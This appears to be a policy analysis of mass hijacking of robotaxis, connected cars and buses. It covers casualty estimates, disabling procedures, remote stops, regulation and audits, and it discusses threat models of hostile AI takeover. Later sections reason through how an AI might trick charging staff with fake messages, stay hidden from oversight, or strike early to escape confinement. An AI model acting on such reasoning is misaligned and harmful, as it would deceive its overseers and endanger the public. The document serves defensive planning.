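Many people would stay indoors if officials asked them to. In April 2013, officials asked this of people in Boston and several nearby towns during the search for one of the marathon bombers, and the streets stayed nearly empty for most of the day. People would have an even clearer reason to keep off the streets if cars were hitting pedestrians there.

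How quickly people left the streets would matter more than battery size. If the rate at which hijacked cars kill people halved every 30 minutes, as the streets emptied and police blocked more roads, total deaths would equal about 43 minutes of killing at the starting rate, whether the batteries lasted 7 hours or 14. If the rate halved only every three hours, the total would equal about 3.5 hours at the starting rate with the smaller battery and 4.2 with the larger one. Doubling the battery life would then add about a fifth to the deaths, while the slower public response would multiply them by five or six.

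This sum assumes that the rate keeps falling, which may be too optimistic. Many people would go out again for food and medicine after a day or two. If some of the cars had stayed parked with charged batteries, the deaths could start again.

Within a few hours, the police could park buses and heavy trucks across the main streets, and companies or utilities could shut off the chargers. Emergency workers could also start disabling cars by hand. The companies' guides explain how, but mostly for cars that have already stopped and are still under the company's control.

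A Waymo Jaguar won't drive itself while a door is open or the parking brake is on. But the parking brake switch and the start button don't work in self-driving mode, and emergency workers normally have to ask Waymo to release the car. In a mass hijacking, hundreds of crews might call Waymo at the same time. The open-door rule might also fail if it depends on software that the intruder has changed. Cutting two battery cables under the hood would be more reliable.

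Tesla tells crews who can't reach its staff to first box in the Cybercab on all sides. They can then cut a loop of cable to disconnect the main battery from the motor. The easiest loop to reach is under the hood, which Tesla normally has to open remotely. A second loop is behind the trim in the cabin.

Clearing a whole city this way would take many crews. San Francisco had over 1,200 Waymos in September 2026. If each car took one crew 15 minutes, including travel, the job would take 300 crew-hours, which is three hours for 100 crews or 30 hours for ten. Towing the cars would take longer. During the 2025 blackout, tow-truck operators told reporters they had towed Waymos for hours (Axios), although the company's figures suggest that people had to retrieve at most 63 of them.

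### What would let a fleet run for longer

For now, the staff who charge robotaxis could end an attack by refusing to plug them in. IT之家's *特斯拉拟用Optimus为Robotaxi充电，终极目标无线充电* (2026) describes Tesla's robotaxis driving themselves to a charging station in Austin, where staff plug them in and move any that have stopped too far from the charger. Cimino's *Voitures autonomes* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars have begun causing problems at charging points in San Diego, so responders might also have to watch chargers outside the company's own depots.

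With wireless charging, nobody would need to plug in the car. TNW's *Tesla is building Superchargers only its robotaxis can use* (2026) reports that Tesla has demonstrated it at up to 25 kilowatts. Ignoring losses, an hour at that power would give a Cybercab enough energy for 7 to 10 hours of city driving. Tesla plans a hub in Austin with 80 wireless chargers (Alvarez, 2026, *Tesla permit reveals 80 wireless Cybercab chargers at new Austin robotaxi hub*). If cars took turns charging, that site could keep roughly 650 to 900 of them running day after day.

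But somebody could still cut the power to a charging depot. Robotaxi depots need land and a large electricity supply, which Axios' *What's next in robotaxis* (2026) describes as the industry's next bottleneck, so there should be few enough of them for a utility to find and disconnect quickly. Tesla's applications for its first robotaxi-only charging sites, in Arizona, give a street address (Electrek, 2026). Automatic charging would weaken the staff's ability to stop the fleet by refusing to charge it, which would leave cutting the power as the main defense. Automatic charging may also arrive late. Tesla said in 2024 that the Cybercab would support only wireless charging, but the cars now on the road have a charging port, and staff plug them in.

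Tesla hopes its Optimus robots will soon plug in its cars, and one of its vice presidents says they might later maintain them. An intruder who broke into one company might then gain control of both the cars and the robots that keep them running. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the robots' hands break and suppliers can't keep up with production. By October, Tesla had put off customer deliveries until late 2027, partly because of the hands (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*).

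Plugging in a cable is also much easier than repairing a car. A robot mechanic would have to find the fault and remove damaged parts, and it would still need new parts that people had made and delivered. Carmakers are making some of this easier. The Cybercab's battery has modules that a mechanic can replace one at a time, and Waymo describes its new Ojai van as more modular for repairs (Electrek). Even so, robot mechanics would matter only in an attack lasting weeks or months.

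A hostile AI could more easily get people to help. It could hire contractors online, or send charging staff a convincing fake message from their company saying the emergency was over. It wouldn't need many workers, since one who plugs in a car every three minutes could connect 160 in an eight-hour shift. Most people would refuse if they knew what the cars were doing, so this would work best before an attack or during a long pause in one.

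If an intruder had secretly changed the software in a few hundred thousand privately owned Teslas, their owners would keep plugging them in at home, and most of the cars would start the day with plenty of charge. Utilities couldn't switch off the home chargers without blacking out whole neighborhoods. Once the attack began, each owner would have to hear the warning and unplug the car before it drove away.

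## Choosing safeguards: disconnection, remote stop and regulation

Disconnecting a car from the internet blocks an intruder's commands along with the manufacturer's software fixes. A remote stop can halt a hijacked fleet, but an intruder could also use it to shut down vehicles that are working normally. Regulators can demand better security, but none of the main rules requires testing what would happen if someone took over thousands of vehicles at once.

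### A switch in every car

Consumer Watchdog saw its 50-cent disconnect switch as a stopgap. It preferred an air gap, meaning no electronic connection between the parts of a car that use the mobile network and the parts that control its motion. It estimated that cars with an air gap would take four or five years to reach showrooms and that half the cars on the road would have one after about 18 years.

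The switch would probably not stop the attack the group itself described. In that scenario, the intruder spends weeks or months infecting cars with code that activates at a set time, so a driver who flips the switch when the crashes begin is too late.

Consumer Watchdog expects the switch to help most after an attack. US airliners stayed on the ground for days after September 11, 2001, and the group argues that making hundreds of millions of connected cars safe again could take months. With a switch, people could drive in the meantime. This works for cars the intruder never reached, but an infected car would still contain the harmful code, and its owner might not know. Workshops would need a way to compare the car's software with a trusted copy before anyone could rely on the car.

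An air gap would also end wireless updates to the brakes and steering. Consumer Watchdog accepts this, arguing that a mechanic can check that a repair has worked and that makers are tempted to sell unfinished software when they can update it cheaply. The Jeep update that cut power to moving hybrids in 2025 supports its case. But workshop repairs are much slower than wireless ones, as the 2015 Jeep recall showed.

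Disconnecting a car can also prevent it from making emergency calls. Since 2018, new car models in the European Union have had to call the emergency services automatically after a serious crash and send their location, which requires a mobile connection.

Three million cars from one maker are about 1% of US vehicles, so a rough estimate of their share of road deaths is 400 a year. If automatic calls prevented 2% of those deaths, which is a guess, keeping the cars permanently disconnected would lead to about eight more deaths a year. Disconnection would then save lives overall only if the chance of an attack that killed 670 people was above about 1.2% a year. If the attack killed 3,000, the threshold would be about 0.3%. Counting the missed safety repairs would raise both thresholds.

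Drivers who used the switch only in an emergency would lose very little. A maker could also give the emergency phone its own modem, with no connection to the brakes or steering, and have the switch turn off the car's other outside connections.

### The Norwegian bus tests

In 2025, the Norwegian transit operator Ruter looked for a compromise between keeping buses connected and disconnecting them. It tested a new electric bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch maker VDL inside a mountain, which blocked outside signals. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong could reach its bus through a Romanian SIM card to update software and run diagnostics. Yutong could also reach the control system for the battery and power supply, so it could in theory stop the bus or put it out of service. The VDL bus could not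 receive wireless updates.

Nobody could drive the Yutong bus remotely, according to Fortune's *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025). Ruter had more than 100 Yutong buses, all with human drivers. Yutong told The Guardian that it used data from the buses only for maintenance and improvements.

Many news reports treated the test as proof that China could switch off Norway's buses. magyarbusz.info's *Norway moves to curb the rise of Chinese buses* (2026) objects that the test did not show any attack or malicious interference. Nahverkehrspraxis' *Norway stages European ‘Cyberbus-Gate’* criticizes Ruter for not testing a modern European bus with online features. This is a fair objection to claims that Yutong's buses are worse than their new competitors, but it doesn't change what Ruter found in the Yutong bus.

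The most useful finding was that Ruter could isolate the bus easily, because only one route led from outside to its critical functions. Ruter decided to put a firewall on that route and delay incoming signals so that its staff could inspect updates before they reached the bus. ScandAsia's *Norway reviews cybersecurity after hidden remote-access feature found in Chinese buses* reports that Ruter also removed the SIM cards, but Ruter's own account does not mention this. Delaying updates holds up urgent repairs as well as harmful changes, and inspection will miss a well-hidden flaw, especially if the maker supplies only a finished file.

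Ruter expects later buses to be harder to isolate because their systems will be more integrated. Experts found flaws in a Chinese update platform that served Yutong and other clients. The provider has fixed the flaws, but a similar one could expose several makers' vehicles at once.

#### The inquiries in Denmark and Britain

Movia, which organizes bus services in eastern Denmark, had asked the country's civil protection agency about Chinese buses before Ruter published its results. Copenhagen's finance department (Økonomiforvaltningen) reproduced the reply in *Opdateret faktanotat fra Movia om kinesiske elbusser* (2025). The agency knew of no case of anyone disabling an electric bus remotely, but told Movia to consider whether one compromised component shared by many buses could allow an attack on part or all of the fleet. It added that any maker's parts could have such flaws.

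Movia's fleet is concentrated enough for this to matter. Yutong had built 43% of its electric buses in service, and Chinese makers together about 69%. Movia estimated that European buses would add 2.2% to 4.5% to operators' costs. That would be roughly 75 to 150 million kroner a year if the increase applied to all 3.4 billion kroner of their 2024 costs. Switching would also be slow, because Movia's contracts can last 14 years and it can't demand different buses partway through.

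British officials were less worried and judged that the risk was under control. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026) summarizes what the minister, Heidi Alexander, told a parliamentary committee in May. She said that about 600 of England's 30,000 buses were Yutong models, and that they received software updates in workshops rather than remotely.

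Updating buses in the workshop prevents someone from changing 600 of them overnight, though a harmful file could still spread from garage to garage. If every Yutong bus stopped, England would lose only 2% of its buses, so it would suffer less than eastern Denmark, although some towns might lose a much larger share.

#### Buying from more than one maker

Norway's transport ministry wants to limit how many buses a single attack could disable. Its August consultation paper, *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse* (Samferdselsdepartementet, 2026), proposes that public buyers spread their purchases across makers and countries. Without new measures, by 2033 about 60% of Norway's buses could come from countries with which it has no security cooperation. The ministry would also let buyers depart from zero-emission rules if they could not find suitable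 electric buses elsewhere.

The same paper cites Norway's police security service, which thinks Chinese actors are unlikely to attack China's own vehicle brands. The ministry admits it knows too little to judge technical fixes.

Buying buses from several makers limits the damage from an attack but doesn't make one less likely. Suppose each maker has a 1% chance per year of an attack that disables all its buses. If one maker supplies 60% of a city's fleet, the city has a 1% chance each year of losing those buses. If six makers supply 10% each, the chance of losing at least a tenth of the fleet rises to about 6%, but losing 60% would take six successful attacks. The average loss is the same, 0.6% of the fleet per year, but a city can manage much better without a tenth of its buses than without most of them. This benefit disappears if the six makers share an update platform.

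### Who should be able to stop a fleet?

A remote stop command depends on the equipment that carries it out. If that is the car's main computer, an intruder who has altered its software can make it ignore the command, so this design is weakest against the deadliest kind of attack. An intruder who has taken over the operator's servers could also use the command to stop every car in the city.

A better design would send the command over a separate radio to an independent safety controller and authenticate it with a key that isn't stored on the update servers. Stopping more than a few cars could require approval from both the operator and the police. Ideally, the cars would leave the traffic lane before stopping. But a controller that can't rely on the main computer may have to stop the car in its lane, which could cause some rear-end crashes.

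A remote stop command looks worth the risk for robotaxis. If San Francisco's roughly 1,200 Waymos were hijacked and aimed at people, they would kill about 600, assuming an average of half a death per car. Suppose a stop command saved half of those people, and a malicious stop killed three through crashes and delayed ambulances. The command would then save lives overall unless malicious stops were more than 100 times as common as such hijackings. The three deaths are a guess, but the Wuhan stoppage caused no reported injuries.

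Carmakers have little safety reason to build a command that stops a car while someone is driving it. Ordinary cars can't seek out pedestrians, and using the command on all of one maker's cars at rush hour could disrupt a whole city. To recover stolen cars, makers can use a much safer command that only prevents a parked car from starting again.

An intruder might also jam the stop signal. A safety controller could guard against this by letting a robotaxi move only while it holds a recent signed permission from the operator. If each permission lasted half an hour, the operator could stop the whole fleet within that time by not renewing them, even if it couldn't reach a single car. If the rate of killing halved every 30 minutes as people left the streets, stopping the cars half an hour into an attack would prevent about half the deaths. It would prevent fewer if the operator was slow to notice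 the attack. However, any network failure longer than half an hour would also strand the fleet.

| Choice | Who can make it | What it prevents | Cost | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's disconnect switch | Maker | New commands and infections while the car is offline | About 50 cents per car | Missed repairs and perhaps lost emergency calls |
| Air gap | Maker | Remote access to brakes and steering | New designs and workshop updates | Dangerous flaws stay open for longer |
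| Delay and inspection of updates | Operator | Harmful updates that inspectors recognize | Skilled staff | Urgent repairs arrive late |
| Separate remote stop | Maker, operator and city | A long hijacking | An extra radio and controller | An intruder could paralyze the fleet |
| Expiring permission | Maker and operator | A hijacking that outlasts the permission | A constant supply of permissions | A network failure strands the fleet |
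| Several makers | City or operator | One attack disabling most vehicles | Possibly higher prices | More suppliers to check |

### What the rules require

The main international rule on vehicle cybersecurity is UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025). The European Union has applied it to all new cars since July 2024. According to Lightwood (2026) in *Buses*, Britain introduced it in November 2025, together with Regulation 156 on software updates.

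Under Regulation 155, a carmaker must have a cybersecurity management system, which an approval authority certifies for up to three years. The carmaker must assess the risks to each type of vehicle, monitor vehicles after their sale and report at least once a year. The threats it must consider include staff who abuse their access to servers, tampering with software before the update process begins, and stolen keys.

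The tests are much narrower than that list. The authority checks documents and tests "a vehicle of the vehicle type", focusing on a sample of the high risks. A maker can therefore pass without showing how quickly it could regain control of 100,000 cars. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* explains that only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval, and that they must pass security requirements on to their suppliers.

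Regulation 155 covers a model until the last car of that model leaves the road, which matters for old cars with fixed keys. But the legal basis for such long duties may be unclear. GlobalAutoRegs lists a request for guidance on duties that continue after production ends, and Regulation 155 is one of the request's examples.

Regulation 156 requires makers to protect updates from tampering, check that they suit each vehicle, keep records and inform the user. If an installation fails, the vehicle must return to its earlier software or reach a safe state. The regulation does not require a staged rollout or limit how many vehicles can receive an update at once.

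The United States has no equivalent approval system, only voluntary advice and recalls. The Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule instead restricts technology based on its supplier. Its ban on certain Chinese and Russian technology starts with model year 2027 for connectivity and automated-driving software, and with model year 2030 for connectivity hardware, or January 2029 if the hardware has no model year. Older software can stay in use under some conditions, and the rule does not cover vehicles over 10,000 pounds, such as city buses. Like the US restrictions on foreign drones, the rule would not protect against a hostile AI inside an American company.

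The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with digital parts, including robots, but exempts cars that go through EU vehicle approval. Since September 11, 2026, makers have had to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. Most other duties begin on December 11, 2027, when makers will have to handle reported flaws properly and normally supply security updates for at least five years. These rules could help with flaws like those in Unitree's robots.

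China's mandatory standards for vehicle cybersecurity and software updates have applied to new models since January 2026 and will apply to existing models from 2028. Carmakers must also file wireless updates with the industry ministry. The draft robotaxi standard that followed the Wuhan stoppage has a drawback, because a car that drives well without a connection is harder to stop by cutting the network.

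### Testing for a captured fleet or an AI insider

None of these rules requires a company to rehearse for the capture of its whole fleet or sets a specific test for an AI insider. Regulation 155 comes closest because it covers threats from staff, and an authority could reasonably ask a maker to count an AI system as staff for this purpose.

A company could run both tests safely. Auditors could rehearse the capture of a fleet by sending every vehicle a harmless command, such as one that writes a line in its log. They would then measure how long the operator took to notice the command and reverse it without using its normal servers.

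To test whether reviewers would catch an AI insider, auditors could plant harmless but suspicious code changes through the account that the company's AI uses to write code. If reviewers miss a tenth of such changes, the chance that they catch 29 in a row is 0.9^29, or about 5%, so catching all 29 would be fairly good evidence that they miss fewer than one in ten. A hostile AI reviewer could still report the auditors' changes and approve its own, so the test is convincing only if people or a different developer's model review the changes.

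### A checklist for one operator

This checklist is for a robotaxi operator, though most of it also applies to buses and robots. Where possible, the evidence is a test that an auditor watches, because a written policy shows only what a company intends. The most important items are the safety controller and the separate stop command, since they could still work after every earlier protection has failed.

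| What the auditor checks | Evidence that would satisfy the auditor |
|---|---|
| The operator knows every route into its vehicles | A shielded test of a randomly chosen vehicle finds no connection missing from the operator's list |
| No person, server or AI system can update the whole fleet alone | The auditor tries with each type of account and fails |
| The released software matches the code that engineers reviewed | A separate build server produces an identical file |
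| Reviewers can catch an AI insider | They find all 29 planted changes without help from the model that writes the code |
| Maps and server settings go through staged releases too | Logs of the last ten changes show a pause and a check at each stage |
| An independent controller can overrule a hostile main computer | On a closed track, it stops a car that testers have programmed to hit a dummy |
| The normal update servers can't rewrite that controller | It rejects software that carries a valid signature for the main computer |
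| The stop command works on a hijacked car | A car with altered driving software stops within a set time |
| One intruder can't misuse the stop command | A request to stop the fleet fails without approval from a second organization |
| Cars cope safely with a lost connection | Test cars with staff aboard leave the traffic lane after the auditor disconnects them |
| The phone company can isolate the fleet | A timed drill disconnects ten cars without affecting other customers |
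| The operator can recover if an intruder locks it out | Staff rebuild the servers from offline copies and repair a test car |
| The operator can replace its signing keys and methods | A test car accepts the new signature and then rejects the old one |
| Emergency crews can disable a car without the company's help | A local crew does so within 15 minutes, using only its own tools and guide |

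## Judging whether the harm could go beyond local mass casualties

Multiplying the earlier estimates gives roughly 600 deaths from a hijacking of today's robotaxis, about as many as occur on the world's roads in a little over four hours. Even a deliberately extreme case would not come close to threatening humanity as a whole. Hijacked machines could pose a greater threat as part of a larger attack, or if robots become far more numerous and capable.

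### Multiplying the factors

The table applies the formula for total deaths to 12,000 robotaxis, the assumed current total, and to 20,000, the number Waymo alone hopes to have by the end of 2027.

| | Low | Middle | Deliberately extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share commanded together (*c*) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Share forced into hitting people (*f*) | 0.01 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Deaths per car before it stops (*h* × *T*) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 10 |
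| Total deaths, 12,000 cars | about 1 | 600 | 120,000 |
| Total deaths, 20,000 cars | 2 | 1,000 | 200,000 |

In the low case, operators halt a harmful update after it reaches a tenth of the cars, and nearly all of those cars still avoid people. The middle value of *c* is roughly Waymo's share of the world's robotaxis.

The middle value of *f*, 0.25, is a guess. In any single hijacking, *f* would probably be close to either zero or one, so 0.25 amounts to a one-in-four chance of the bad outcome. The 600 deaths are therefore an average over possible hijackings. Three in four would kill hardly anyone, and one in four would kill about 2,400 people.

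The extreme case assumes that an intruder takes over every robotaxi company at once, that no safety controller works and that each car kills ten people. Ten is about twice the average per attack in an unusually deadly six months, when 15 attacks killed 71 people, half of them in a single attack (Jenkins and Butterworth, 2025, *Is It Time to Think Seriously About Vehicle Ramming Attacks?*). This column is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because it is very hard to see how 12,000 cars could each kill that many people.

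Changing one factor at a time from the middle case shows that *f* matters most. Raising *f* from 0.01 to 1 increases the total from 24 deaths to 2,400. Varying deaths per car over the plausible range of 0.1 to 2 moves the total from 120 to 2,400, and varying *c* moves it from 150 to 1,500. Adding 8,000 cars raises it only from 600 to 1,000, although if all 20,000 belonged to one company, *c* could be close to one and the total would be about 2,500. Makers can also do more about *f* than about the other factors, by fitting an independent safety controller.

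About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads in an ordinary year. The extreme case for 20,000 cars would kill as many people as two months of ordinary road deaths, or about one person in 40,000 worldwide.

Privately owned cars could kill many more people. Suppose an update let 300,000 of one maker's cars drive with nobody aboard, and an intruder took control of all of them. At half a death per car, they would kill 150,000 people. That rate comes from attacks with one vehicle, and nobody has shown that an update alone could make the cars drive unoccupied. Such an attack would be a national catastrophe, and the evidence doesn't rule it out as firmly as one would like.

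### Why killing everyone is so much harder

If each hijacked car killed ten people, killing the world's more than 8 billion people would take over 800 million cars. That is more than twice the number of connected cars in the world. Most of those can't steer themselves toward people, and people could also take shelter indoors.

In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, Turchin made a similar estimate for small drones built as weapons. If each drone can kill only one person, killing everyone would take about 10 billion drones, with the population rounded up. At $30 each, they would cost at least $300 billion, not counting the cost of delivering them or overcoming defenses. Turchin puts the chance of extinction from drone swarms alone at about 1%, and thinks they are much more likely to contribute to a wider catastrophe such as a world war.

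Military drones have improved a lot since then. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, cites an estimate that AI could bring the cost of each death in war below $400, and judges that Ukraine's drones have almost reached that level. Even at $400 per death, killing everyone would cost more than $3 trillion.

A hijacker can use machines that other people have already bought. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger describe a computer virus with some AI abilities that adapts to many kinds of hardware and spreads worldwide. It would need to be good at only a few things, such as finding flaws and tricking users, and could be less intelligent than people in general. They think such a virus might cause extinction if it took over billions of sophisticated, largely autonomous robots.

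The world is a long way from having billions of such robots. Even if shipments of humanoids doubled every year from their 2025 level, the total would not pass one million until 2031 or one billion until 2041.

#### RAND's test with deadlier weapons

In 2025, the American research organization RAND studied whether an AI could cause human extinction by much more powerful means, namely nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering to overheat the planet. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team of three started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it.

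The team thought some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. The team concluded that causing human extinction would be "immensely challenging", but could not rule it out for pathogens or geoengineering.

RAND's extinction study did not cover hijacked civilian machines, but it found that the world's nuclear warheads would probably not be enough to cause human extinction. There are about as many robotaxis as warheads, and a robotaxi is far less destructive, so hijacking them all certainly wouldn't be enough either.

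Extinction is a very high bar, however. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's warning that a capable adversary might combine methods. The study adds that a small surviving population would be much more vulnerable to the next disaster, even a natural one.

#### Surviving without people

RAND researchers found that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the intent to do it, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to get people's help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep operating without people. A hijacked fleet would give it a little of that control but wouldn't help it operate without people.

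For Alexey Turchin, the central problem is that an AI that wanted to kill everyone and outlive them would first need robots to run its power stations, computers and factories. If it killed most people before it had those robots, the electricity would fail and the AI would stop running. An AI that didn't care about its own survival could attack without them, but by RAND's reasoning it would probably stop running before it had killed the last survivors.

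In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI could meet the requirement. Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, thinks AI will more likely than not be able to meet it within ten years. Lee, a journalist, gives a median estimate of 50 years, with less than a 10% chance in the next 20.

Cotra and Lee's disagreement is partly about what holds humanoid robots back. Cotra thinks it is mainly their software, so a cleverer AI could quickly make existing bodies useful. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate, because robots lack anything like a human hand and may need repairs after days of work. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the relevant human abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. He also doubts that AI would have the many unwritten details needed to keep a chip factory running.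 Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this work because automating it is profitable.

GPT-6 Astra's large gain on tabletop tasks suggests that robot software can improve very fast, but Tesla's trouble with robot hands that break suggests that the hardware will take longer. For now, an AI that killed the people who maintain it would lose the support it needs to keep running.

### Defeating people without killing them all

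*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a Cold Takes blog post by Holden Karnofsky, argues that AIs could defeat humanity just by having greater numbers and resources, without being much more intelligent than people or having superhuman weapons. Karnofsky defines defeat as killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone, so it includes outcomes short of extinction.

The argument starts from the fact that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Once a company had trained the first AI that could do roughly any job a person can do remotely, the same computing power could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That number is equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers, recruit human allies and eventually obtain military equipment.

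Karnofsky assumes that the AIs share a hostile aim and coordinate, because he is asking only whether they could win. The weakest step in his argument is probably how a large number of AI copies would gain physical power. People could switch off the computers that run them, so the AIs would need somewhere safe to operate. He suggests several ways they might get it, such as having human allies own the property, but calls this part speculative.

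In Karnofsky's account, AIs may come to run cars and robots because companies find it profitable, and these machines are only a small part of the AIs' resources. The harm calculated for hijacked fleets is therefore not an upper limit on what a hostile AI could do. An AI with hundreds of millions of capable copies would probably have more effective ways to cause harm than using self-driving taxis.

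### Hijacked machines in support of another attack

In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) consider hijacked civilian cars, drones and robots. They warn that a single software update could put millions of robots under the control of an AI-enabled adversary. In their most serious scenario, some machines carry out an attack while others block the routes emergency services need. They do not estimate how many machines this would take or how many people would die. They think the benefits of robots outweigh the risks in most settings.

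#### Blocking roads and delaying help

Cars can block a road just by stopping, so their ability to avoid people, which limits deaths more than any other factor in the main calculation, gives no protection here. Ordinary connected cars matter more than robotaxis because only they are numerous enough to close a large city's streets.

The number of extra deaths depends on how many people the other attack injures. If 5,000 people urgently need a hospital and blocked roads delay them enough to raise the share who die from 10% to 30%, the delays would add 1,000 deaths. If only 50 people were injured, the delays would add ten. These percentages are guesses, but hijacked machines could add more deaths by stopping than today's robotaxis would cause by hitting people in the middle case.

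This supporting role would add little to the largest catastrophes. Crews could clear most stopped cars within days, but a pandemic lasts for months. In a nuclear war, blocked roads would add little to the destruction. RAND's extinction study found that an AI using pathogens would have to reach isolated communities afterward. Robotaxis are poorly suited to that because they depend on mapped cities and regular charging. The supporting role is therefore most worrying in an attack that injures thousands of people within a few hours.

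#### Spreading fear

An attack can sometimes achieve more through fear than through the deaths it causes. In May 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after German bombing killed roughly 1,000 people in Rotterdam, about one in 9,000 of the population. By then a German army was in the country, and Germany had threatened to bomb other cities. Hijacked cars could frighten people off the streets, but they can't occupy a country, and the threat would weaken as owners disconnected or disabled their cars.

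The loss of trust might last longer than the attack. Vermeer and colleagues point out that companies would have to find out what went wrong and show that their machines were safe again. If robots had already taken over much of the repair work, there might not be enough trained people to restore essential services. This is a reason to keep some human repair crews as robots spread, though robots do very little repair work today.

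#### Guarding sites

An AI might also want machines to protect the buildings that house its computers, but hijacked civilian machines would make poor guards. Their batteries would run down within hours of activity, and police could block them with heavy vehicles. Somebody could also cut the power to the building. Karnofsky's AIs would rely more on secrecy, human allies and military equipment they already operated. Guard robots bought by a site's owner would be more useful than stolen taxis, because they could have their own chargers and spare parts.

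### Would an early strike give the AI away?

An AI with ambitions beyond a local attack has a good reason not to hijack a taxi fleet. The attack would leave almost everyone alive and warn them that a hostile AI existed. Governments could then shut down data centers and disconnect vehicles, and the AI might lose its chance to achieve its larger aims. Karnofsky makes a similar point by comparison with revolutions, in which people mostly avoid isolated, doomed attacks and wait until they see a real chance of winning together.

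But a shutdown might not follow quickly. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise run four times at RAND, with 50 participants in all, 17 of them current or former US officials. The participants played the president's national security team after a fictional cyberattack through self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people.

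Participants in the exercise did not know at first who was responsible for the attack. They favored a forceful response if China had launched it and rapid cooperation with China if a rogue AI had, but they could not easily do both. All four groups wanted to shut down the affected machines but doubted that the government could. In the second half, participants learned that AI agents were responsible and had spread through computer systems around the world.

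The researchers wrote the confusion and the spread into the scenario, so the exercise isn't evidence that a real attack would unfold this way. It does show that experienced officials might hesitate or even blame the wrong country. Companies might stop their own vehicles sooner, as Waymo did during the San Francisco blackout, but finding an AI that has copied itself to other computers is much harder.

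Waiting also carries risks for the AI. Suppose it would have a 50% chance of success if it stayed hidden for two years, and a 1% chance if it struck now. With a 5% chance of discovery each month, its chance from waiting would be

0.5 × 0.95^24 ≈ 15%

so waiting would be far better. With a 20% chance of discovery each month, the result would be

0.5 × 0.8^24 ≈ 0.2%

and striking now would be better. Turchin and Denkenberger include a case of this kind in their classification, in which an AI that its creators have confined causes a catastrophe in order to escape. Better detection could therefore make an early attack more tempting if people found signs of a hostile AI but were slow to act on them.

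Some hostile AIs wouldn't make this calculation. An AI might be following orders from someone who wanted an immediate attack, or it might want to harm people now and have no larger plan.

Exposure may not lead to a general shutdown either. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control. Much stronger models have appeared since then. Axios also mentions recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own, and people have kept using AI. Karnofsky expected roughly this response to scattered incidents. A fleet attack that killed hundreds would be much harder to ignore.

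The objection therefore suggests that a patient AI would be less likely to start with a hijacking, but it could still use hijacked fleets later. Owners would repair their systems after an attack, so the AI might be able to use a flaw only once. That would give it a reason to save the flaw until stopping the cars could help a larger attack succeed.

### What would change the judgment

Millions of capable humanoids under one update system would matter more than any likely growth in robotaxis. If one maker had 100 million robots in homes, half were switched on, and one in ten of those killed one person, 5 million people would die. That is more than four years of road deaths worldwide, but less than a tenth of 1% of humanity. If the same robots were split equally among ten makers with separate update systems, a single hijacking would kill about 500,000 people.

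The possible harm depends on how many kinds of task the robots can do, as well as how many robots there are. Vermeer and colleagues prefer specialized machines, noting that a hacked Roomba can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. They also suggest that robots receive updates only while at rest and wired to an authorized charging station. That would block many wireless attacks, but the station could still deliver a harmful update that the maker had signed.

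The main sign of an extinction risk would be robots that can keep power stations, mines and chip factories running without people. Production figures alone won't show whether robots can do this. Lee's point about repairs suggests a better measure, how long a robot can do varied physical work before a person has to fix it. If robots could repair one another and make their own replacement parts, an AI would no longer need living people to maintain it.

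The most urgent uncertainty is about cars that people already own. A carmaker could test, on a closed track, whether new software alone would let a customer's car drive with nobody aboard and ignore a dummy in its path. If the car did both, and the maker had sold hundreds of thousands of them, the national catastrophe in the calculation would become a realistic possibility. If a controller that the update couldn't change stopped the car every time, *f* would be close to zero for that model, however many were sold.
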